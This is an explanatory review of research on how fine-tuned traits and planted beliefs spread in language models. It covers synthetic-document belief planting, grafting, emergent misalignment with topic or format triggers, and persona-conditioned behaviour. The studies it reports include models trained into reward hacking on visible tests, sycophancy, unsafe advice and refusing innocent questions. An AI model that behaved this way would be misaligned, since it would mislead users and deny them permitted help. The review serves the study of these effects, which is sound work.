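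Each scenario had only about five conversations, so a small change in conduct could have gone unnoticed, but the difference between the interviews and the other scenarios was large. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on liberal or conservative conversations produced a similar pattern. The effect on the model's views shrank as the questions became less similar in meaning to the training topics, though training still affected the results of a separate test of gender bias.

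### Moving a belief from one model to another

Most experiments add synthetic documents after post-training, whereas a model acquires most of its real knowledge before it. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tried a method they call grafting. They train the pre-trained model on the documents, record how its weights change, and add that change to the post-trained version of the same model:

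grafted weights = post-trained weights + (pre-trained weights after the documents − pre-trained weights before them)

They compared this with training the post-trained model directly. For five false claims in Qwen3-14B, the scores out of 100 were as follows:

| Model | Belief in the planted claims | Gap between real and made-up names | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the documents | 9.8 | 87.3 | 78.9 |
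| Direct training | 92.8 | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| Direct training, stopped early | 84.2 | 60.3 | 66.3 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 80.5 | 78.1 |

To measure the gap, Nutter and colleagues asked the models whether various names were real or fictional and recorded the probability of "real". The gap is the average for real names minus the average for made-up names unrelated to the training documents, such as the drug tavoxidine. Direct training had the unusual side effect of making the model more inclined to accept made-up names as real. Grafting mostly avoided this, and the row for early stopping shows that weaker belief in the planted facts is not the reason.

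Documents describing a model's behaviour, such as self-promotion, had an even larger effect. After direct training on these, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 1% before and 25% after grafting. Here, a general tendency to treat things as real spreads to unrelated answers, rather than the planted fact itself. This tendency seems to come mainly from adding the documents late. When Nutter and colleagues trained a model on the documents before post-training it, the average probability it gave to made-up names being real was only 5 points higher than in a model trained without the documents.

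Grafting also allows a rare comparison of facts and behaviour within the same training run. In Llama 3.3 70B, belief in the entities invented for the documents was slightly higher in the grafted models (98%) than in the directly trained ones (95%). But grafting raised the score for showing the described behaviour only from 27 to 43, about a third of the increase from direct training, which raised it to 75.

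The difference was much smaller in Qwen3-14B, and further training on conversations almost eliminated it in Llama. A behaviour learned from examples was even harder to transfer. Direct training on bad medical advice made Qwen3-14B give harmful answers to 15% of unrelated questions. The grafted model almost never gave harmful answers until Nutter and colleagues multiplied the weight change by about three. Behaviour may therefore depend more on the post-trained weights it was learned with than factual belief does.

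### Mentions where the fact does not belong

Slocum and colleagues measured intrusion with questions at increasing distances from a planted claim. One claim was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and won unanimous approval from US regulators. In fact, its approval was controversial, and the drug was later recalled. A close question asked how regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases, and a distant one asked what to consider before choosing a career in health policy. A third kind of question had no real connection to the claim but included words that might prompt the model to mention it. For example, a novelist asked how to make committee votes emotionally moving, and the model wrote a scene about Relyvrio's trial results.

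After training on the documents alone, models mentioned the planted subject much more often than the original model did, even when the question was only distantly related to it. Models trained with the tag and the web pages mentioned it only somewhat more often than the original. Slocum and colleagues counted any mention of the subject, whether or not the model got the facts right, so these rates don't measure how often users would read a falsehood.

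### Priming by a single text

Sun and colleagues found intrusion after training on one short text instead of 40,000. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro produce most of a set of 1,320 texts, each containing one of 12 keywords from four themes:

| Theme | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Colours | mauve, vermilion, purple |
| Places | Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada |
| Jobs | nutritionist, electrician, teacher |
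| Foods | ramen, haggis, spaghetti |

Each keyword had 110 texts, ten in each of eleven styles, ranging from true statements through dull stories and false encyclopedia entries to words in random order. Sun and colleagues trained the model on each text in a separate run. The text filled one of the eight places in each batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row, and ordinary training data filled the other seven. They then tested the model on unrelated sentences that called for a word from the same theme.

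Suppose the probability of "vermilion" as the colour of sand rises from 0.001 to 0.05, a ratio of 50, and its probability as the colour of polluted water rises from 0.01 to 0.02, a ratio of 2. The priming score is the average of these ratios, 26. A few sentences where the word was originally very unlikely can therefore account for most of a high score.

Sun and colleagues could predict this score before training from the probability the model assigned to the keyword where it appeared in the training text. Priming usually followed when that probability was below about 0.001, with very little priming at higher probabilities. (The 0.001 in the worked example is a different quantity, a probability in a test sentence.) The relationship held in the PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama families. It appeared after only three presentations of a text, even with 20 batches between presentations.

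The keyword's improbability seems to cause priming as well as predict it. When Sun and colleagues rewrote texts to lead up to the keyword more gradually, priming fell, although the model still learned the original text. They say they do not yet understand the mechanism. One possible explanation is that a surprising word requires a larger change to the weights, and that this change causes the model both to memorise the word and to overuse it. Consistent with this, memorisation and priming rose together in PaLM-2 during the first five training steps, but they did not in Llama or Gemma.

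Learning new facts can also cause errors in answers where those facts do not appear. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model answered 93% of a set of familiar questions correctly early in fine-tuning. Its accuracy then fell by about 15 points as it learned new facts, but remained stable when the training data contained only facts it already knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that such errors mainly affect facts of the same type as the new ones, though some affect other types. Priming is also strongest within the keyword's theme.

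### Personal details in irrelevant answers

Leaking a personal identifier is more serious than mentioning a colour where it doesn't belong. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained open chat models with up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of real customer-support messages from a booking service. They trained versions with personal details left in and versions with them removed, then asked both philosophical questions.

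The models often returned to the subject of their training in these answers. Models trained on personal details also leaked sensitive identifiers, although the questions had nothing to do with bookings or customers. Swapping the two speakers' roles in the training data reduced the leaks but did not stop them.

The same training reduced the share of strong refusals on a set of harmful requests from an average of 42.6% to below 10%. The models trained on personal details were the worst affected, and more than a tenth of their responses were both harmful and contained personal data. This makes it hard to tell how much of the leakage on such requests comes from intrusion and how much from a general loss of caution. The philosophical questions give clearer evidence of intrusion, because an ordinary answer to them has no reason to mention a customer.

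*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that models can also memorise personal data that appears only in the inputs of their training examples, not in the replies they learn to write.

### Knowledge or a more frequent word

Priming might mean that a model has learned something about vermilion, or only that it has become more likely to produce the word. A general rise in the word's frequency cannot fully explain priming, because the effect was much weaker in sentences about countries and jobs than in sentences about colours.

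An earlier experiment is better evidence on this point. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) wrote five passages that contradicted common knowledge and compared each with a mundane passage and a jumbled one containing the same keywords. One contradictory passage dated the first mammals to 79 million years ago. After training on it, the model also used 79 for how fast mammals run and how far they travel. The mundane and jumbled passages caused significantly less of this priming, so repeated exposure to the keywords does not explain it alone.

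In priming, the model seems to have learned that a word fits a certain kind of gap, such as one for a colour or for a number connected with mammals. That is more specific than learning to use the word more often, but much less specific than learning the fact. It isn't knowledge in the usual sense, since the date when mammals appeared implies nothing about their speed.

Slocum and colleagues found a similar separation with whole facts. They told models that the models had recently been trained on some false information and asked what it was, then repeated the question with "true" in place of "false". The models named the planted subject about equally often in both cases, so whether they named it depended on how prominent the subject had become, not on whether they treated the claim as true.

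The tag and the web pages also reduced unwanted mentions without much weakening belief in the claim. Some unwanted mentions remained, as we would expect from Huang and colleagues' account of learned associations. But a model can rely on a planted fact when the subject comes up even if it rarely mentions the fact unprompted, so a check of everyday answers could easily miss it.

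## Training a trait in one setting and testing it in others

A trait can appear in many more answers than a planted fact can, so researchers can train it in one setting and count how often it appears in others. The new setting may have a different system prompt, topic or kind of text. A trait may still appear after one of these changes but not after another.

### The same examples under different system prompts

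Zhao and colleagues trained four behaviours into two small chat models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Behaviour | Training examples | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Goblin mentions | Replies to varied messages, all mentioning goblins | Share of replies that mention a goblin |
| Short reasoning | 4,802 brief, correct solutions to mathematics problems | How much shorter the solutions are than under other prompts |
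| Sycophancy | 1,000 replies praising a user's correct greatest common divisor | Share of replies that confirm a wrong one |
| Reward hacking | Replies that exploit the stated grading method | Share of programs that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones |

In one of the reward-hacking examples, a user asks for a program that recognises palindromes and lists five tests. The assistant's program simply looks for the test inputs and returns the expected answer to each.

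For each behaviour, Zhao and colleagues kept the training examples the same and changed only the system prompt. They used 15 prompts, four behaviours and two models, which made 120 fine-tuned models. (They report 15 prompts but list 16.) Most of the prompts assign the model a character, such as a secretary, an angel or a homunculus. The others include "You are a helpful assistant", direct requests for particular behaviours and a string of random text. Zhao and colleagues then tested each model under its own training prompt and all the others.

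After training on the goblin examples under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under other prompts. Narrowness, the difference between the two rates, was 16.6 points. It was much larger, 61.9 points, when the training prompt instead described a nerdy, playful mentor.

Narrowness also varied with the behaviour. Under the same mentor prompt, it was only 26.0 points for sycophancy and 18.5 for reward hacking. The test questions may explain part of this gap. Every sycophancy question is about a greatest common divisor, as in training, and every reward-hacking question is a request for a program. Even under a new system prompt, then, the familiar kind of question can cue the behaviour. The goblin examples answer messages on many subjects, so the system prompt is almost the only constant feature that training can link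 to the habit.

### Distance from the default assistant

Zhao and colleagues looked for a way to predict narrowness before any fine-tuning. Their measure compares the untrained model's internal state under a system prompt with its state when there is no system prompt:

1. They put the system prompt in front of 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and run the model on each.
2. They record the activations at the last token of the input, just before a reply would begin, and average them over the passages. This gives one vector, or list of numbers, for each layer of the network.
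3. They repeat this without a system prompt to get the vectors for the default assistant.
4. In each of nine middle layers, they calculate the cosine distance between the two vectors, and then take the average.

distance = average over layers of [ 1 − cos(prompt vector, default vector) ]

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The measured distances can be very small, such as 0.0221 for the mentor prompt. Zhao and colleagues use the middle layers because early layers mainly reflect the wording of a prompt, and late layers increasingly specialise in choosing the next token.

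Prompts further from the default tended to produce narrower behaviour. Zhao and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each behaviour and then averaged the four results. For Qwen3-4B, the average Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, was 0.72. The average Spearman correlation, which considers only their rank order, was 0.60. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 0.59 and 0.47. (The paper's abstract says that narrowness rises with similarity to the default, but the results show that it rises with distance.)

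A Pearson correlation of 0.72 means that distance accounts for about half the variation in narrowness, and 0.59 means about a third. Each underlying correlation is based on only 15 training prompts. The Spearman figures are lower, possibly because a few unusual prompts produce much of the Pearson correlation. Zhao and colleagues say that the relationship varies in strength between behaviours and may not always be linear. They recommend using distance only to rank training prompts by how narrow the result is likely to be, not to estimate how far a behaviour will spread.

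### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Zhao and colleagues explain the correlation with their Persona Hierarchy Model. They propose that the default assistant influences a model's behaviour under every system prompt, even one that assigns another character. If the training prompt produces a character close to the default assistant, fine-tuning changes this shared part of the model and the behaviour spreads to other prompts. If the prompt produces a more distant character, fine-tuning mostly changes what is specific to that character.

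A simpler explanation does not require a shared persona. A model might learn to mention goblins whenever the prompt has certain features, and a prompt that barely changes the model's internal state would be a poor cue. The distance measure does not distinguish between these explanations. Even the string of random text, which describes no character, has a distance from the default.

Zhao and colleagues went beyond correlation by moving a prompt closer to the default before they trained any of the behaviours. They put the mentor prompt in front of 8,000 web passages and trained the model to give the responses it would have given without a system prompt. For comparison, they also trained it to give the responses it would have given under other characters' prompts, such as that of an amnesiac. The results for the mentor prompt were as follows:

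| Preparation | Distance from default | Goblin narrowness | Sycophancy narrowness | Reward-hacking narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Match the amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Match the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |

This is good evidence that distance, or something that changes with it, affects how far sycophancy and reward hacking spread. It is less convincing for goblins, because narrowness was still 51.3 points after the distance had almost disappeared. The experiment also fits the simpler explanation, because training a model to respond as if the mentor prompt were absent teaches it to ignore the prompt, which would make the prompt a worse cue.

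*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories in which each character had a distinctive behaviour. The default assistant mostly adopted the behaviours of helpful characters, but system prompts describing other kinds of character could bring out the other behaviours. The same pattern appeared in base models, which have no default assistant and where a sarcastic and dismissive persona named Fred adopted the behaviours of sarcastic and dismissive characters more strongly.

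If this account is right, a behaviour spreads to the personas that most resemble the one it was learned with, whether or not the default assistant is among them. The two accounts can be compared by training a behaviour under one unusual character and testing it under another very similar one. The behaviour should spread if resemblance between the characters is what matters, but not if distance from the default is. Zhao and colleagues' grid includes many such pairs, but the narrowness measure averages over them.

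The grid also covers only system prompts. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether distance would predict anything when the context comes from earlier turns of a conversation, a document or how the user frames a question.

### Emergent misalignment

A trait can also spread from one topic to another without a change of system prompt. In the best-known example, emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also claimed, for example, that AI should enslave humans.

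According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, *人工知能* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before fine-tuning but did so more than 80% of the time afterwards. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The trait therefore also appeared outside code, but much less often.

Training on material other than insecure code can also make a model misbehave in unrelated settings. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained to give wrong information about car maintenance. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, its first suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Training on wrong answers in any of several other subjects had a similar effect, while training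 on correct answers did not. OpenAI also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding its o3-mini model for incorrect information or vulnerable code.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently across training runs with different random seeds. Larger models were more likely to show it. The effect appeared late in training, after a model had almost finished learning the task, so stopping earlier could often prevent it. A single test at the end of training can therefore make the spread of a trait look more inevitable than it is.

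### Predicting the rate on a new topic

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked whether the rate of a trait on its training topic predicts its rate on others. They studied two traits, which they call personas:

- Unsafe advice, trained on questions about either medicine or extreme sports. One reply tells a beginner at skateboarding to start with large sets of stairs and leave off protective gear.
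- Sycophancy, trained on questions about either law or medicine. One user believes that a company should answer a legal threat by sending its competitor all its confidential information, and the assistant agrees.

The tests for unsafe advice covered subjects such as cooking, home repair and cybersecurity, and those for sycophancy covered subjects such as finance and sport. A language model judged whether each answer showed the trait.

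Mukherjee and colleagues used five models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and varied training choices such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Some runs barely learned the trait, while others showed it in nearly every answer. For each pair of topics, the runs roughly followed a straight line, provided that Mukherjee and colleagues first transformed the rates:

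Φ⁻¹(rate on new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on training topic)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A change of a few percentage points moves the position much more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Each pair of topics has its own fitted intercept α and slope β.

Suppose that β is 0.6, close to the slope they found between medical advice and home repair, and that α is −0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. If a model gives unsafe advice on half of medical questions, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, so the predicted position for home repair is −0.5. This corresponds to a rate of about 31%. Higher rates on the training topic give these predictions:

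| Rate on training topic | Position | Predicted position on new topic | Predicted rate on new topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 31% |
| 84% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 54% |
| 98% | 2.05 | 0.73 | 77% |

Ordinary changes to training settings, such as a lower learning rate or a shorter run, mostly move a model down the same line, so the trait spreads less only because the model has learned it less well. But training only the later layers did lower the line's slope for unsafe advice.

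### How good the prediction is

The straight line fits the data well. Mukherjee and colleagues measure fit with R², which is 1 if the line accounts for all the variation between runs. With all five models combined, R² was at least 0.9 in 14 of their topic pairs, and it was 0.97 for medical advice and home repair. A developer would usually want to predict the behaviour of a model that was not used to fit the line, so the researchers tested this by fitting the line to four models and predicting the results for the fifth.

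These predictions were less accurate for unsafe advice, with a median R² of 0.67, compared with 0.94 for sycophancy. In seven of the 50 tests for unsafe advice, R² was negative, so the predictions were worse than using the average of the held-out model's own results. One cause is that models sometimes have different slopes. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

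The R² scores of 0.67 and 0.94 exaggerate the difference in accuracy, since the typical error was about ten percentage points for both traits. R² compares the error with the variation in a model's results, so the same error produces a lower score when the results vary less. Predictions with an error of ten points can distinguish a model that will often give unsafe advice from one that rarely will, but they are much too imprecise to show that a harmful behaviour will stay below 1%.

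The rates also depend heavily on how the judge defines unsafe. Mukherjee and colleagues classed 25.4% of the medical and home-repair answers as unsafe under their own criteria, but only 4.3% of the same answers as misaligned under the stricter criteria from the first study of emergent misalignment. Most of the answers they call unsafe are therefore bad advice that does not meet the stricter definition. The probit relation held under both sets of criteria, with similar slopes.

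### Sycophancy and unsafe advice

Sycophancy spread to new topics more completely than unsafe advice did. Models were about as sycophantic on new topics as on the training topic, whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. They suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily, so new topics are effectively the same as the training topic for this trait.

The test questions may be partly responsible. The sycophancy questions all come from one source, and in the published training examples, a user gives a first name and then states a mistaken belief. If the finance and sport questions follow the same pattern, the model can recognise the type of question even though the topic is new. A language model wrote most of the unsafe-advice questions on new topics separately from the training data, so they probably resemble the training questions less. A fair comparison of the two traits would need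 equally varied questions for each.

A second possible reason is that agreeing with the user requires no knowledge of the subject. A sycophantic answer about finance can restate the user's belief and praise it, whereas an unsafe answer about home repair has to contain a specific mistake. This is speculative, but it would also help explain why sycophancy spread further than goblin mentions in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. A user's mistaken belief gives the model something to agree with under any system prompt, but an ordinary message gives it no reason to mention goblins.

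### Topic and task

Mukherjee and colleagues tested for unsafe advice only with requests for advice, like the questions used in training. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They separated the topic of a request from the task, meaning what the user wants the model to do with that topic. Their training data covered 12 combinations of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They trained a model to give misaligned answers in one combination at a time, then tested it on all 12.

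The misalignment carried over more strongly when only the topic changed than when only the task changed. A model trained to be a harmful tutor in one subject was often a harmful tutor in the others, but a model trained to give harmful criticism was much less harmful as a tutor. However, misalignment carried over strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because in both the model can tell the user directly what to do.

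Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in a small model that they trained from scratch on artificial sequences, which let them set exactly how similar two topics or two tasks were. Greater similarity of either kind increased the spread, but task similarity had the larger effect.

Some requests also leave little room for a harmful answer. A summary of a mathematical passage can hardly be harmful without becoming incoherent, whereas an open question about a risky investment can be answered harmfully in many ways. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each request left for a harmful answer before it saw any answers, and the requests it rated higher tended to receive more misaligned answers. A low rate of misaligned answers on summaries may therefore mean only that the task gave the trait little opportunity to appear.

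Tests that change only the topic probably overestimate how far a trait will spread in ordinary use, where people ask a model to do many different things.

### From chat to an agent's emails

One experiment tested whether trained characters remain recognisable when a model works as an agent, calling software tools to complete a task instead of simply replying to a user. It used models from *Open Character Training* (2025), which gives the default assistant a new character in two stages of training. A larger model writes replies in character, following a system prompt that describes the character's traits. In the first stage, the smaller model learns from pairs of one user message and one reply, without the system prompt, so the examples contain no instruction that could act as a cue. In the second, it learns from introspective text generated in character.

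The later experiment tested ten characters, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a remorseful one, in versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. In the chat test, each model answered 300 user messages with no system prompt. In the agent test, each model received a long system prompt describing its tools and circumstances, then worked on a task until it sent an email. A separate classifier predicted the character from the chat answer or the email body.

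The classifier's F1 score combines the share of a character's texts it finds with how often it is right when it names that character. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among the 11 characters would score about 0.09. In chat, the average F1 scores were 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. In the agents' emails, the averages ranged from 0.29 to 0.55.

The emails still showed some of the trained characters, since emails from models without character training scored close to chance. But much of what the classifier could recognise in chat was missing. In a follow-up test, the researcher removed the tools and other agent instructions and asked the model to draft the email instead. Most of the drop in scores came from the agent setting, and some came from writing an email.

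These scores do not show how often a trait appeared. The classifier learned to recognise the characters from chat answers, so it may have missed a character that came through differently in an email. The agent test also added a long system prompt, which could have weakened the character even without any tools. Still, the result suggests that a trait can depend on a feature of the training data that nobody chose as a cue. Here, that feature may have been the chat format in which the models learned their characters.

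### From sports teams to politics

In all these experiments, the trait is recognisably the same in the new setting. Terry (2026) looked for a more indirect effect in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on fewer than 100 examples each, all with the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy learned to name teams from coastal US states, and the other teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern model more conservative.

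Terry then asked nine political questions, each requiring a number from 0 to 9. On eight of them, the untrained model gave one number a probability above 95%. The answers of both fine-tuned models were more spread out, and some had moved several points. Both models often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, while the untrained model rated it at 5. Both also occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, while the untrained model almost always rated it at 9.

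But the two models' answers usually resembled each other, with no clear political direction. Both supported gun rights more than the untrained model did, and both also supported abortion. The regions cannot explain changes that the two models share, which more likely come from something the two sets of examples have in common.

One such feature is that every example states a preference with complete confidence. Before fine-tuning, the model tends to begin by saying that, as an AI, it has no personal opinions. Terry suggests that fine-tuning may have taught the models to express opinions. If so, a general willingness to take sides spread from sport to politics, but which political sides the models took did not follow from the training data.

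Terry also suggests that the models simply became less coherent. When asked to explain a score for abortion, the coastal model once replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". The southern model sometimes gave gay marriage a 1, then wrote in its explanation that the score should have been 9. Training on one repeated question with very short answers may have damaged the models enough to make their scores partly random. Terry could have checked this by training a third model on equally short answers to a factual question. If its political answers had spread out in the same way, expressing preferences could not have been the cause of the spread.

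The result is therefore weak evidence that a preference about sport changes political views. But it does show that fine-tuning can change an unrelated answer even when the trained content hasn't spread to it, so researchers need a comparison model that had similar training without that content.

### Whether prompts and topics are separate questions

Spread across system prompts and spread across topics can come apart, so a test of one cannot replace a test of the other. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues changed both. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with the same system message. They then asked general questions that had nothing to do with finance, both under that message and under five other settings, one of which had no system prompt. They repeated this with four different messages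 and recorded the share of misaligned answers:

| System message in training | Under the same message | Average under other settings |
|---|---|---|
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% |
| A random deployment code | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% |
| A homunculus character | 67.0% | 27.7% |

Every figure in the table is for a new topic. Under the training message, the misalignment spread to new topics about equally in all four models. Under other settings, its rate varied much more with the message used in training, and was lowest for the homunculus. When Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the default assistant, the rates under other settings fell below 5%, while those under the training message stayed near or above 60%. A trait can therefore spread to new topics and still depend on the prompt it was trained with.

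This pattern makes sense if fine-tuning changes a character. In Anthropic's persona selection model, the assistant is a character whose traits largely determine how it behaves. OpenAI suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task, and how that person would behave elsewhere. On this view, the character stays the same when the topic changes but may be replaced when the system prompt changes. A homunculus that gives reckless financial advice may well be reckless about other things, but its recklessness has no bearing on how an angel or the default assistant behaves.

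However, a topic can also act as a cue, as a system prompt does. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when they changed the road trip in a standard remark about being bored to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. A question about making a quick buck "in the maritime industry" produced misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. The misalignment spread well beyond recipes, but only to other subjects connected with the sea.

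The format of an answer can have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it questions unrelated to code. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned. When a system prompt asked the model to put its answer in a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. With the same prompt and only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3%.

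The ordinary conversations probably matter because they show the model examples without the trait. If every example shows the trait, as in Mukherjee and colleagues' training data, the model has no evidence of where the trait should stop. When some examples lack it, the model can learn which feature separates the two groups, such as fish, a Python string or a system prompt. This suggests that prompts and topics may limit a trait through the same process, even though a trait can spread beyond one of these limits and not the other.

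Zhao and colleagues' distance measure could help test this idea. A researcher could measure how far questions about fish move the model's internal state from its usual position, then check whether that distance predicts how closely a trait stays with the topic. Their grid only has distances for system prompts, so the correlation of 0.72 is not evidence about topics.

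## Giving a named persona its own beliefs and habits

Slocum and colleagues' documents treated each planted claim as true. The documents in *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona* instead called a claim false and attributed it to Qwen3, the character that Alibaba's chat model Qwen3-32B normally plays.

### The Qwen3-32B experiment

The researchers compared two hypotheses about how a chat model relates to its character, in this case Qwen3. The predictor hypothesis is that the model predicts what Qwen3 would say and outputs that, even if it means repeating a mistake the model could have avoided. The just-persona hypothesis is that the model and the character are the same thing, so the model uses everything it has learned to pursue Qwen3's aims, which include honesty and avoiding harm. Such a model should give the correct answer even if it has learned that Qwen3 is well known for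 getting it wrong.

For each false belief, the researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning with about 20,000 documents, averaging 1,000 tokens, and two ordinary web pages for every document. One set described Qwen3 as wrongly believing that the enzyme pyruvate dehydrogenase can work without lipoic acid. (The belief that chlorine gas is safe was only their illustration of the design, and they never trained a model on it.) They then tested the model under five system prompts:

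| Name | Content of the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Qwen | One line telling the model that it is Qwen3, made by Alibaba Cloud |
| Claude | The same line with Claude and Anthropic |
| Role-play | An instruction to imitate Qwen3 as closely as possible |
| Long | A detailed description of Qwen's products, safety rules, tone and knowledge |
| None | No system prompt |

The model answered 16 questions four times under each prompt. Eight questions were about Qwen3's reputation for the error and eight about the fact itself. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for how clearly it expressed the relevant belief. Because scores of 5 and 6 stand for ambiguous answers, a middling average could come from a mixture of true and false answers or from many ambiguous ones.

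### Knowing about an error and making it

After training, the model could recall Qwen3's supposed error under all five prompts. When the researchers asked which AI model gets this enzyme wrong, it named Qwen, even under the prompt that identified it as Qwen.

The model made the error more often under the three prompts that involved being Qwen3, most often under the role-play prompt. In one answer under the Qwen prompt, it denied that the enzyme needs lipoic acid and invented recent research in support. Under the Claude prompt, it called lipoic acid essential and correctly explained why. These two answers are not typical, because the researchers picked them for their contrast. But they show that the same weights can also produce the correct answer, so the false one does not come from ignorance.

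With no system prompt, the model made the error about as rarely as with the Claude prompt, so the default assistant mostly kept the correct belief, even though it is a Qwen model and the documents were about Qwen. The name in the prompt seems to have mattered more than which model was answering.

These tests mainly measure whether the model recalls a belief when asked about it. The published questions for a similar belief, about the metal in the enzyme carbonic anhydrase, all concern that enzyme, and many mention the false answer. Nobody tested whether the model would use Qwen3's error in a larger task, as Slocum and colleagues did with the smart oven.

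Letting the model reason before answering also delayed the effect. Without reasoning, the false belief appeared under the Qwen prompts within 500 training steps, but it took more than 3,000 steps to reach the same score when the model reasoned first.

The researchers tried nine beliefs in total:

| Subject of the false belief | Harmful to a user? | Did the model assert it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lipoic acid | No | More under the Qwen prompts |
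| Carbonic anhydrase | No | More under the Qwen prompts |
| Carnitine | No | More under the Qwen prompts |
| Haemoglobin | No | Not much, even under the Qwen prompts |
| Great Wall of China | No | As much under the Claude prompt as under the Qwen prompts |
| Nickel carbonyl | Yes | Less than the harmless beliefs |
| Diethyl ether | Yes | Little |
| Hydrofluoric acid | Yes | Little |
| Eating laundry detergent pods | Yes | Very little, except under the role-play prompt |

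Only three of the five harmless beliefs clearly fit the expected pattern. The Great Wall misconception did not, possibly because the model was already familiar with it. The researchers do not explain the other exception, the haemoglobin result.

### Why harmful beliefs had less effect

Nickel carbonyl is a highly toxic compound that can form at room temperature. The documents described Qwen3 as believing that the compound forms only in industrial conditions, above 200°C. Under the Qwen prompt, the model sometimes repeated this belief, though less than it repeated the harmless ones. In one answer it added that an ordinary laboratory fume hood was adequate protection.

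A model that only predicted text would presumably treat both kinds of belief the same way. The researchers therefore suggest that the model is more like an actor with values of its own, who will act out a character's harmless mistakes but resists the dangerous ones.

The harmful beliefs might also simply be less plausible. The researchers doubt this, partly because they think plausibility has mattered little in earlier work. But Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model assigned to a false answer before training was the best predictor of whether training would instil it. Measuring that probability for all nine beliefs would show whether plausibility explains the difference.

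A reader commenting on the study suggested that post-training has instead taught the model to suppress false or dangerous statements whichever character is speaking. That would explain the results about as well as an actor with values, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The reader recommended testing something neutral, such as a favourite colour.

### The same documents in the prompt

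In another test, the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them. The user's first message contained up to 30,000 tokens of randomly selected documents (about 30), followed by a filler question. This gave the model the information about Qwen3's supposed error, but the model did not make the error under any of the system prompts.

This differs from Slocum and colleagues' result. On most of their tests, putting a false claim in the system prompt worked about as well as training the model on it. Their prompts presented the claim as true, whereas here it was labelled as false in the documents, so the correction was in the model's context when it answered. The researchers suggest that safety training teaches models not to adopt arbitrary bad behaviour from a prompt. They also admit that the setup was crude, since users rarely send a model dozens of documents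 about its own mistakes.

### Habits taught by description

The researchers used the same method to teach habits. After training on documents in which Qwen often uses the name "Thorne", the model did so too under the Qwen prompt, but not otherwise. The habit involves nothing false or dangerous, so this is close to the neutral test the reader asked for. It suggests that a description can give a named persona a habit when the habit is neutral.

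Another set of documents described Qwen as refusing innocent questions about China. When the prompt called the trained model Qwen, it declined to suggest gifts for a funeral in Beijing, citing restrictions on sensitive topics. When the prompt called it Claude, it recommended snacks, tea or a donation to charity. As in the lipoic acid example, the researchers chose these answers for their contrast, but the model also refused more often overall under the Qwen prompt.

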